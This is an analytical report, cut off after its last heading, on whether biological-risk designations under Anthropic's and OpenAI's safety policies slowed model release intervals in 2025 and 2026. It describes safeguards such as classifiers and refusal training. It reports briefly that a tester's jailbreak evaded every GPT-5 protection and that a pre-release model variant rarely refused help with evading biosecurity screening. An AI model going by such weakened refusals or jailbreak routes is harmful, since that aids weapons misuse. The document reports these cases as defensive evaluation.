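# Did Biological Safeguards Slow Frontier AI Releases? Launch Intervals at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

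## What are the biological designations, and when did they become the default?

Anthropic and OpenAI develop large language models, the AI systems behind the assistants Claude and ChatGPT, and release new ones several times a year. Both companies have published policies for handling dangerous abilities in their models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The policies work similarly. The company names a dangerous ability, such as competent help with making a biological weapon, tests new models for it, and commits not to release a model that has it until certain safeguards are ready.

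A designation is a company's formal decision to treat a particular model as having the dangerous ability, which makes the safeguards compulsory. Anthropic made its first biological designation in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent. By the autumn of 2026, even Anthropic's smallest new model had one. Requiring safeguards before launch could slow a company down, but how much depends on what the safeguards are and how sure the company has to be before it applies them.

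### What the thresholds describe

Anthropic's 2025 policy paired a capability threshold, CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), with a package of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic STEM backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain, produce or deploy these kinds of weapons.

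Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) had two parts. The Deployment Standard requires the model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The Security Standard requires Anthropic to protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system, against theft by most attackers. Earlier Claude models ran under ASL-2, which Anthropic's launch announcement described as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and defending against opportunistic theft.

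OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each category of risk, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful counterfactual assistance that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Assistance is counterfactual if it goes beyond what the same person could have managed with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI can release a High model outside the company only if its misuse safeguards and security controls both meet the High standard.

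A model reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, once connected to the right tools, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. OpenAI has not specified safeguards for that level, so under the framework it must halt further development until it does. In its announcement of the framework, OpenAI wrote that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones.

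ASL-3 and High cover nearly the same risk, that a chatbot could turn an amateur into a competent maker of known weapons. Neither is mainly about states or expert laboratories, though OpenAI wrote that it had also guarded against models helping experts with known biological threats. Each company assesses its own models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

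### The safeguards, one by one

Refusal training is the oldest measure and the only one built into the model itself. Anthropic already used it under ASL-2. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes how OpenAI trained the reasoning version, GPT-5 thinking, to refuse every request for weaponisation help and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics (research that could serve a vaccine or a weapon). OpenAI then tried the model on prompts from experienced testers with biology PhDs who had set out to break it. GPT-5 thinking responded safely 92.1% of the time, against 82.9% for its predecessor, o3. The remaining layers exist because refusal training still fails some of the time, about 8% in this test.

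Refusal training can also weaken from one version of a model to the next. In October 2026 the biosecurity group SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, with its outer safeguards switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, although earlier checkpoints had refused them under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, which illustrates the risk of relying on a single layer.

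Real-time classifiers are automated systems, separate from the model, that screen requests and answers as they pass and can block them. For its version, Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that divides uses of the model into three categories: prohibited, possibly permissible but related to the threat, and plainly harmless. Anthropic then generated synthetic prompts and answers for each category and fine-tuned language models on them to block harmful exchanges and let the rest through. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

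Anthropic's safeguards target universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably defeat a system's safety mechanisms. Anthropic chose this focus because the biosecurity specialists it consulted described weapons work as slow, prone to failure and dependent on many rounds of help, so a jailbreak that extracts one fact would be of little use. Anthropic therefore does not try to stop the model from giving out commonly available single facts, and it cites the chemical formula for sarin as an example.

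OpenAI's classifiers work in two tiers. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the answer as weaponisation, high-risk dual use or low-risk dual use, which determines whether the user may see it. In testing, the fast tier caught 96% of biology conversations. On a set of deliberately hard cases, the reasoning tier caught about 84% of the dangerous content, and roughly a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI deliberately chose to catch more dangerous content even though this meant blocking some legitimate work. With GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it added activation classifiers, which monitor the model while it generates an answer and can stop it partway, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains.

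Offline monitors analyze conversations after the fact. Because no user is waiting for a reply, they can use more computing power and be more accurate, but they cannot stop misuse as it happens. Anthropic uses them to estimate how often people get past the classifiers and how often the classifiers flag harmless requests. It also runs a bug bounty that pays researchers for reporting universal jailbreaks, and contracts with threat-intelligence firms that watch public forums and black markets for such jailbreaks.

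OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers with expertise in biological threats to find people trying to build a weapon. It bans their accounts and in extreme cases may notify the police. For GPT-5, the company also let outside developers label each of their users in requests to the model, so that OpenAI could ban one person without cutting off a whole application.

In rapid response, Anthropic ranks each new jailbreak by severity and aims to reinforce its classifiers against it within days to weeks. In one method, "jailbreak proliferation", a language model writes many variations on the attack, and Anthropic trains a classifier to block similar inputs. This works well against attacks that closely resemble the original and less well against those that differ more.

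The ASL-3 standard requires rapid remediation because nobody expects the first version of the defences to hold for ever. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, for instance, the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that evaded every layer of the model's protections. OpenAI was still patching the jailbreak when it published the system card, and argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered enough alerts to get banned. Safeguards can therefore count as "sufficient" despite known holes, as long as the company thinks they make serious misuse slow and conspicuous.

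Weight security guards against a thief who copies the model and runs it without the safeguards above. Anthropic lists more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a restriction of staff computers to approved software. The least conventional control limits how fast data can leave the secure environment. Because a model's weights are very large files, this makes copying them slow and easier to notice. Anthropic called the outbound limits preliminary in May 2025, and it designed the whole standard against sophisticated non-state attackers. OpenAI describes a similar mix of access control, infrastructure hardening, limits on outbound data and monitoring, in much less detail.

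Vetted exemptions exist because the same classifiers hinder professional pathogen researchers. Anthropic can exempt an organisation from certain classifier actions after verifying that it is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy, and it continues to monitor exempted organisations. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it was building an equivalent programme for life scientists that would give approved customers detailed answers on dual-use questions but none on weaponisation.

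By September 2026, Anthropic's product range included a version of a model that was exempt from some safeguards. Its Transparency Hub, a public page that summarises the tests and safeguards for each model, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with two levels of safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos is open only to members of trusted access programmes and users of a security product.

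### Designation without proof

Neither company showed in its first designations that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 while stating that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed it. The evidence was suggestive. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work, and some outside testers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Anthropic said it could not rule the capability out. In a precautionary designation like this one, the company applies the safeguards because it cannot rule out the danger.

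The RSP's wording made this default nearly unavoidable. It called for the higher standard both when a model reached a threshold and when Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Uncertainty was therefore enough to require safeguards, and uncertainty grows as models improve, because evaluations take longest to interpret near the threshold.

After launching Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2, Anthropic decided to put enhanced protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were required and to start debugging them. It kept the option of withdrawing ASL-3 from Opus 4 if further testing showed that the model didn't need it.

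In June 2025, OpenAI executives said they expected upcoming models to trigger the company's high-risk biological classification soon (Fortune, 2025). In the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, published on 17 July, OpenAI wrote that it had decided to "treat" the launch as High as a precaution, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It used almost the same wording for GPT-5 thinking in August.

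There is a good case for this approach, because wrongly withholding safeguards could contribute to a catastrophe, while wrongly applying them blocks some harmless questions and uses some computing power. It also lets a company launch a model without first settling a hard scientific argument. However, outsiders can learn fairly little from the label. Someone who reads that a model "is ASL-3" may conclude that it can help an amateur make a weapon, when Anthropic has only declined to rule this out.

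This was still unclear after more models and more testing. In September 2026, sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5.1 that it was "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes our threshold" for known chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI eventually adopted firmer wording. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November 2026 system card, quotes the company's determination that both GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold in biology and chemistry. But Mowshowitz noted that results on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly, and SecureBio found mixed changes and no distinct step up. If the firmer wording reflects a gain in capability, that gain came in earlier models.

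### Anthropic: from ASL-3 to CB-1

For most of this period Anthropic sold Claude in three sizes, with Opus the largest, Sonnet in the middle and Haiku the smallest and cheapest. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Opus 4. It released Sonnet 4 the same day under ASL-2, after finding that the model's gains did not approach the level of concern. Opus 4.1 launched under ASL-3 in August 2025, and Sonnet 4.5 became the first mid-sized model to do so in September. Haiku 4.5 launched under ASL-2 in October because Anthropic judged that it posed only a limited risk of helping with weapons. Opus 4.5 launched under ASL-3 in November.

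Anthropic had asked whether Opus 4 might be dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards, but for Sonnet 4.6, launched in February 2026, it asked only whether the model exceeded one that already had them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 reports that the model scored below previously released models in all of the company's CBRN evaluations. On the automated evaluations as a whole, it performed at or below Opus 4.6, which had ASL-3, so Anthropic gave it ASL-3 too.

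By early 2026, Anthropic had two reasons for applying ASL-3 security to a Claude model, which made the label ambiguous. One was biological risk, and the other was the possibility that a model could automate the work of Anthropic's own junior researchers. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security for the weights of any model that crossed that second threshold. The company did not believe that its models fully qualified but applied the measures anyway.

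In 2026, the year it also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, Anthropic changed its terms for chemical and biological risk. A model counts as CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with only basic technical training produce existing chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers significant help with novel weapons, and depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. As of October 2026, no model on the Transparency Hub had reached CB-2. Expert testers of Mythos 5.1, for instance, found weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor technical calibration. Opus 5.5 did not improve on those weaknesses.

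CB-1 and ASL-3 are close enough to treat as equivalent when following one model line through time, but ASL-3 is a set of safeguards and CB-1 is a level of capability, so CB-1's predecessor is CBRN-3. CBRN-3 also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, which CB-1 leaves out, and its definition did not separate known weapons from new ones. Anthropic used both systems for a while. It deployed each of Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 "with ASL-3 protections, treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", while its entries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 mention CB-1 and no ASL level.

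The designation also no longer determines how strong a model's safeguards are. Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are all CB-1 and share one set of protections. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are also CB-1 and fall short of CB-2, but Anthropic gives them an expanded set that also restricts dual-use research biology, so two CB-1 models can respond quite differently to the same virology question.

The designations first covered Anthropic's smallest model size in October 2026, with Haiku 5.5. Anthropic treated the model as meeting CB-1 after automated tests alone, without the human experts and participants it uses to test frontier models. The designations reached this size partly because small models had improved. On four tests related to the threshold, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5, the mid-sized model before it, but below Opus 5.

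### OpenAI: from reasoning models to everything

OpenAI designated its slower models but not its fast ones. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a system of several models, including a quick one for most questions and a "thinking" one that reasoned at length before answering harder ones. OpenAI designated the thinking model and extended the classifiers to all traffic on it and on the smaller GPT-5 thinking mini. It did not designate the quick model, which handled most of what people asked ChatGPT.

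That arrangement lasted about nine months. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, issued for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, describes largely the same safety approach as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so the thinking models kept the safeguards from version to version. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first fast model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry.

The test results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) make that decision look generous to the model. OpenAI ran four biology tests:

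- On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the model beat the median expert's score of 22.1%.
- On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it fell short of the 54% that PhD scientists had reached.
- On a quiz about tacit knowledge, it passed the experts' 80% only if refusals and partial safe answers counted as correct.
- On questions drawn from 52 unpublished protocols, it came in below the expert benchmark of 36.4% and below the models OpenAI compared it with.

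That is one clear pass out of four. OpenAI explained in some detail why it also treated the model as High in cybersecurity, but for biology it only stated the designation.

Two months later OpenAI treated all three sizes of GPT-5.6 as High: Sol (the flagship), Terra (a cheaper option) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest). It fitted the safeguards to each model's abilities, and only Sol and Terra got the activation classifiers.

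| Model and launch | Designation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 | Precautionary; Anthropic could not rule out the need |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High | Precautionary; no definitive evidence |
| GPT-5 thinking, August 2025 | Treated as High | Precautionary; no definitive evidence |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | None (ASL-2) | Limited weapons risk |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | ASL-3 | At or below Opus 4.6, which had ASL-3 |
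| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Treated as High | No separate argument; mixed results against experts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, July 2026 | Treated as High | OpenAI's assessment; safeguards fitted to each model |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | CB-1, with ASL-3 protections | About as capable as models already treated this way |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, October 2026 | CB-1 | Automated tests near Sonnet 5, below Opus 5 |
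| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | Meet High | OpenAI's determination |

### When "default" is a fair word

A designation is the default when a new model receives it without anyone making a particular case for it. By that definition, the biological designations became the default a little later than a count of models would suggest. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet lines both launched under ASL-3 from September 2025, and OpenAI's main reasoning models were designated High from August 2025.

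ASL-3 can be called Anthropic's default from February 2026, when Sonnet 4.6 received it based on a comparison, despite weaker weapons-related scores than its predecessors. Haiku remained the exception until October. High can be called OpenAI's default from May 2026, when the company gave a fast model that designation in a single sentence, although the model trailed the experts on most of its biology tests. From July, when all three GPT-5.6 models were designated High, the designation no longer depended on a model's size or price either.

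## Did the time between releases lengthen, hold steady or shorten?

The time between releases became much shorter at Anthropic. At OpenAI it stayed about the same for the main models but shortened if smaller models are counted. Anthropic launched new models on four separate days in the twelve months before Claude Opus 4, its first model with a biological designation. It did so on eight days in the twelve months beginning with the Opus 4 launch, and then on nine days in under six months. OpenAI's main models came a median of 57 days apart before GPT-5, its first designated flagship, and 56 days apart afterwards.

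A release interval is the number of days between two successive launches in a given series, and the choice of series matters a good deal here. In every series, models that a company launches on the same day count as one launch, and only language models count, not image or voice models. The median, which is the middle interval when all are sorted by length, is a better guide than the average because one very long interval can pull up the average.

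The gap that ends with a company's first designated model is in neither the "before" group nor the "after" group. It is treated separately because any one-off delay from building the safeguards for the first time would appear there.

### Anthropic's launches

Anthropic keeps one release log for developers (*Claude Platform release notes*) and another for users of its apps (*Release notes*). The two give the same date for every launch they both include. The dates for the Claude 3 models come from *Anthropic's large language models*, a list on the reference site systems-analysis.ru. That list dates Claude 3.5 Haiku to 22 October 2024, along with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the developer log gives 4 November as the date Haiku reached customers. The table uses the later date.

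| Launch | Date | Days since previous launch | Days since last model in the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet | 4 March 2024 | | |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13 March 2024 | 9 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 99 | Sonnet: 108 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 October 2024 | 124 | Sonnet: 124 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4 November 2024 | 13 | Haiku: 236 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 112 | Sonnet: 125 |
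| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 | Opus: 444; Sonnet: 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | Opus: 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 | Sonnet: 130 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | 16 | Haiku: 345 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 40 | Opus: 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | Opus: 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 12 | Sonnet: 141 |
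| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 58 | Opus: 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | Opus: 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 | New line |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | 21 | Sonnet: 133 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 24 | Opus: 57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 39 | Fable: 84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 21 | Opus: 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September 2026 | 6 | Sonnet: 90 |
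| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | 9 | Haiku: 357 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 33 | Fable: 69 |

Among launches open to all customers, the median gap was 99 days before Opus 4 and 28.5 days after it. Opus 4 itself came 87 days after the previous launch. Of the sixteen launches after Opus 4, only Haiku 4.5 came without the heightened biological safeguards.

Anthropic's launches continued to become more frequent after the designations began. The first seven gaps after Opus 4 averaged 47 days, and the next nine averaged 23. Anthropic had five launch days in 2024 (from March), six in 2025 and twelve in 2026 up to 9 November, so most of the speed-up came well after ASL-3 first applied.

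Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within fifteen days, the tightest cluster in the record and one of the most recent. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as Anthropic's first release since the company "called for pacing the frontier". Anthropic can argue that smaller models don't move the frontier, and it judged Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 less capable than Opus 5.5 on most of its safety tests. But Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, 48 days after Opus 5.5, so the call did not lead to an obvious pause in releases at the top of its range either.

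### Opus sped up and Sonnet did not

All of the speed-up came from Anthropic's larger models. The company released six new Sonnet and Haiku models in the 444 days from Claude 3 to Claude 4, counting Sonnet 4, and six more in the 536 days from Claude 4 to Fable 5.2. Over the same two periods, new releases in its two largest lines, Opus and Fable, rose from one (Opus 4) to ten.

The Opus line changed most. Anthropic let 444 days pass between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4, and the gaps since then have been 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, with a median of 70. This sixfold drop overstates the acceleration, because Anthropic released no Opus model in its 3.5 and 3.7 generations, and Sonnet was its best model for most of that time. Anthropic improved its best available model every three to four months throughout.

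The Sonnet line has the steadiest history of the three original sizes, so it offers the best available like-for-like comparison. Its gaps were 108, 124, 125 and 87 days up to Sonnet 4, and then 130, 141, 133 and 90. The first three of the later gaps are longer than any earlier one, so Sonnet models arrived slightly more slowly for more than a year. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) then appeared on 28 September 2026, 90 days after Sonnet 5, a shorter gap than all but one of the first four. The average gap rose from 111 days to 123.5, or about 11%, but each average covers only four gaps.

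Sonnet first received the designation with Sonnet 4.5, so the 130-day gap before that release spans the change. The later gaps are 141, 133 and 90 days. Measured this way too, Sonnet releases first slowed a little and then returned to about their old pace.

The time between Haiku releases barely changed. Anthropic took 345 days to go from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Haiku 4.5, and 357 days from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5, the first Haiku with a designation. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models as they appear, wrote that Haiku 4.5 was "very much showing its age" by then. His complaint concerns the whole year's wait, most of which fell before anyone could have been preparing the new model's release.

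No model line shows a clear case of a lasting slowdown that came with a designation. Opus releases became much more frequent after a long absence, Sonnet releases slowed slightly for a year, and Anthropic updates Haiku about once a year with or without a designation. Fable began in June 2026 and has carried the heightened safeguards from the start. Its gaps of 84 and 69 days between releases are close to the Opus line's median, but there is no earlier Fable to compare them with.

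### Anthropic under other counting rules

The result for Anthropic as a whole does not depend on including the small models or on most other choices. The rows below give median gaps in days.

| Counting rule | Before Opus 4 | After Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every launch open to all customers | 99 | 28.5 |
| The same, plus the invitation-only Claude Mythos Preview | 99 | 24 |
| The same as the first row, with Fable 5 dated from its return | 99 | 33 |
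| Without Haiku models | 124 | 40.5 |
| Only models at the top of the range | 124 | 55.5 |

The second row adds Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released on 7 April 2026 as a limited preview, open only to invited organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Later Mythos models don't change the count because Anthropic launched each on the same day as a Fable model.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it on 12 June under a US export-control directive, and restored it on 1 July. The third row counts 1 July as the release date, which raises the median from 28.5 to 33 days.

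The last row includes only launches that gave Anthropic a new leading model for general customers. It includes Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic described at launch as having the highest intelligence across most tasks, but excludes Opus 5, which Anthropic said came close to Fable 5 at half the price. The gaps after Opus 4 are then 75, 55, 56, 73, 70, 42, 12, 84, 21 and 48 days. Whether Fable 5.2 belongs in this group is debatable, because Opus 5.5 had already matched Fable 5.1 on most work, but leaving it out only changes the median from 55.5 to 56 days.

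This is the strictest of the five rules and the most relevant to safety, since the hardest questions about weapons concern the strongest models. The median gap still fell by 55% under this rule, compared with 76% under the most generous one.

With so few early gaps, chance could in principle explain some of the difference. The row without Haiku models has three gaps before Opus 4 (108, 124 and 125 days) and fourteen after it, the longest of which is 75 days. If the seventeen gaps were in random order, the chance of the three longest coming first would be 1 in 680. The 87-day gap that ended with Opus 4 is also longer than any that followed. Gaps in one company's schedule are not independent, so the 1 in 680 is only a rough guide, but a change this clear is very unlikely to be due to chance.

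Shorter gaps between releases might also mean smaller improvements. In *The Release Clock*, an analysis of release dates across the industry, Segreto (2026) calls release frequency "marketing noise" unless the improvement with each release holds steady. Some of Anthropic's launches were small. For example, the company described Opus 4.1 as an incremental update.

Other releases brought large gains. Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, where Sonnet 5 had scored 10.3% three months earlier. Nobody has measured the gain from every release on a common scale for the whole period, and old benchmarks become too easy to be useful. The intervals therefore show only how often Anthropic was willing to release a new model publicly, and it had to complete the designation process again each time.

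### OpenAI's launches

Most of the OpenAI dates come from systems-analysis.ru's *OpenAI's large language models*, a list that runs to 26 June 2026. Its dates match OpenAI's system cards wherever a card gives a month for the same model.

The dates for autumn 2026 come from other sources. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026), an article on the technology site Android Authority, reported the launch on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, a limited set of organisations got access that day, and paying ChatGPT users and developers got it over the following days, so the date is a few days early for most customers. The best date for GPT-6 Sol and Luna is 22 September, because *Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Willison, 2026) links to a post Willison wrote about them that day.

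OpenAI also keeps a running list of its system cards on its *Deployment safety* page. GPT-6.1 Terra is listed between an October update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna and a 29 October update to Luna, which suggests it launched in October. GPT-6.2 followed in November.

A number in the table's last column means the model belongs to the main series. The series excludes most smaller and faster versions, the "pro" versions (which use more computing power), open-weight models (which anyone can download) and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI launched as a model for developers.

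| Launch | Date | Days since previous launch | Days since previous main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 July 2024 | 66 | |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 56 | 122 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 84 | 84 |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 57 | 57 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1 family | 14 April 2025 | 46 | |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 2 | 48 |
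| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 55 | |
| gpt-oss (open-weight) | 5 August 2025 | 56 | |
| GPT-5 family | 7 August 2025 | 2 | 113 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 3 March 2026 | 26 | |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini and nano | 17 March 2026 | 12 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 37 | 49 |
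| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May 2026 | 12 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (limited preview) | 26 June 2026 | 52 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 69 | 69 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | 19 | |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 2026 | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | | 59 to 88 |

In the main series, the five gaps from GPT-4o to o3 have a median of 57 days, and the seven from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra have a median of 56. The averages differ more, at 68 and 56 days. Whichever November date is used for GPT-6.2, the later median stays at 60 days or below. The gaps vary widely in both groups, from 27 to 122 days in the earlier group and from 28 to 97 days in the later one, so the main series can support at most the conclusion that the time between releases stayed about the same.

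OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to selected organisations on 26 June 2026 and to everyone in July. The table uses the June date. Using any July date instead would lengthen the gap after GPT-5.5 and shorten the gap before GPT-6 Astra by the same amount, and the median for the later period would be between 49 and 56 days.

The 113 days between o3 and GPT-5 are the only long gap that coincides with a first designation. This gap is the longest in the main series since o1-preview, and the 97 days that followed are the next longest. Counting the 113-day gap in the later group gives medians of 57 days before and 60 after, a tiny lengthening. Counting it in the earlier group gives 70.5 and 56, a modest shortening. Because the direction of the change depends on this choice, neither result supports a firm conclusion.

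The medians are similar, but OpenAI's pace varied. It released models quickly in early 2025, with gaps of 57, 27 and 48 days, before any of its models had a biological designation. Releases then slowed around GPT-5, sped up over the winter (gaps of 29, 56, 28 and 49 days) and have slowed again since April 2026. The two gaps between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra average 66.5 days, whichever release date is used for GPT-5.6, and the gap from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra was at least 59 days. OpenAI's flagship releases in the second half of 2026 were therefore further apart than over the winter, but still closer together than in 2024.

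### Which OpenAI models count?

The figures of 57 and 56 days are nearly equal, but removing one or both of two models that don't fit neatly in the main series changes the answer. The first, o3-mini, was a small model. It counts because it was the first of the o3 generation to reach the public, but later small models such as GPT-5.4 mini do not. OpenAI built the second, GPT-5.3-Codex, for long-running programming tasks rather than general use.

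| Counting rule | Median before GPT-5 | Median after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Main series | 57 | 56 |
| Main series without o3-mini | 84 | 56 |
| Main series without GPT-5.3-Codex | 57 | 66.5 |
| Main series without either | 84 | 66.5 |
| Every launch in the list | 56 | 29 |

Dropping the coding model and keeping o3-mini makes OpenAI appear to have slowed down, and the opposite choice makes it appear to have sped up a lot. Only the first and fourth rows treat the two periods alike. The fourth is the cleaner comparison because it counts only large, general-purpose models in both periods. In that row, the median gap fell by about a fifth, from 84 to 66.5 days. With only four gaps before and six after, this is weak evidence of a speed-up, but it is not evidence of a slowdown.

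Counting every launch, the median gap fell from 56 days to 29, but the average fell only from 50 to 37. The median overstates the change because OpenAI now tends to launch models in the same family a few days or weeks apart. In March 2026, for example, it launched GPT-5.4 two days after GPT-5.3 Instant, and GPT-5.4 mini twelve days after that. These clusters add many short gaps, so the median falls much more than the number of launches rises.

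Counting launches per twelve months avoids this problem, because three launches count as three however they are spaced. OpenAI launched models on eight separate days in the year up to 6 August 2025, and on ten in the year that began on 7 August with GPT-5. Its main series went from five launches to seven, or from four to six excluding o3-mini and GPT-5.3-Codex. These rises of between a quarter and a half are much smaller than Anthropic's, which doubled its launches from four to eight over its own comparable periods.

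These counts also suggest that Anthropic increased its number of flagship releases, while OpenAI kept releasing flagships at roughly the same pace and added more models alongside them, including fast versions for ChatGPT users and smaller ones for developers. From May 2026 those additional models also had biological designations, so a rule that counts only flagships would miss a growing share of the launches to which the safeguards applied.

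### Industry-wide counts

Published figures suggest a much larger change than either company's own record does. Segreto counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between them was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Like the tables above, his count treats models launched on the same day as one.

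Most of that fall comes from more companies releasing models. If three companies each release a model every two months and three more join at the same pace, the industry-wide gap halves even though no company has sped up. Segreto calls the industry figure largely a composition effect for this reason. A safeguard that delayed one developer by a month would barely change the industry figure, so the figure is little use for judging whether safeguards caused delays.

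His averages for single companies are more useful. Anthropic's average gap was 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's was 103, 52 and 35 over the same periods. By these figures, both companies roughly halved their gaps each year, which fits the Anthropic record above but differs considerably from the flat 57 and 56 days at OpenAI.

The launch dates explain the difference. Segreto's Anthropic averages match the gaps between launches within the same calendar year, which leaves out gaps that span New Year. Two of the longest gaps are therefore missing, the 125 days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 73 days before Opus 4.6. If each gap is counted in the year it ends, the Anthropic averages become 116, 66 and 36 days, which is still a steep fall but a little slower than a halving each year. His 2024 Anthropic figure also leaves out Claude 3 Haiku, while his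 2025 figure matches the launch dates only if Haiku 4.5 is included.

Calendar-year averages obscure when OpenAI sped up. The 2024 average of 103 days comes from just two gaps, the 122 days before o1-preview and the 84 days before o1. OpenAI then released o3-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3 in the first four months of 2025, and a calendar-year average groups these models with GPT-5 and later models. Dividing the record at the first designated flagship instead puts them in the earlier period, where they belong if the question is what changed after the safeguards arrived. OpenAI did speed up after 2024, but most of the change came before GPT-5.

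## Can the change in pace be put down to the safeguards?

The launch dates alone cannot show how the safeguards affected the pace of releases. Anthropic launched leading models about twice as often after its first designation, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the safeguards sped the company up, which makes little sense. Several other things that affect pace also changed over the same months. The dates do set an upper limit on any delay, but it is a loose one, at several weeks per launch.

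### Why before and after is a weak comparison

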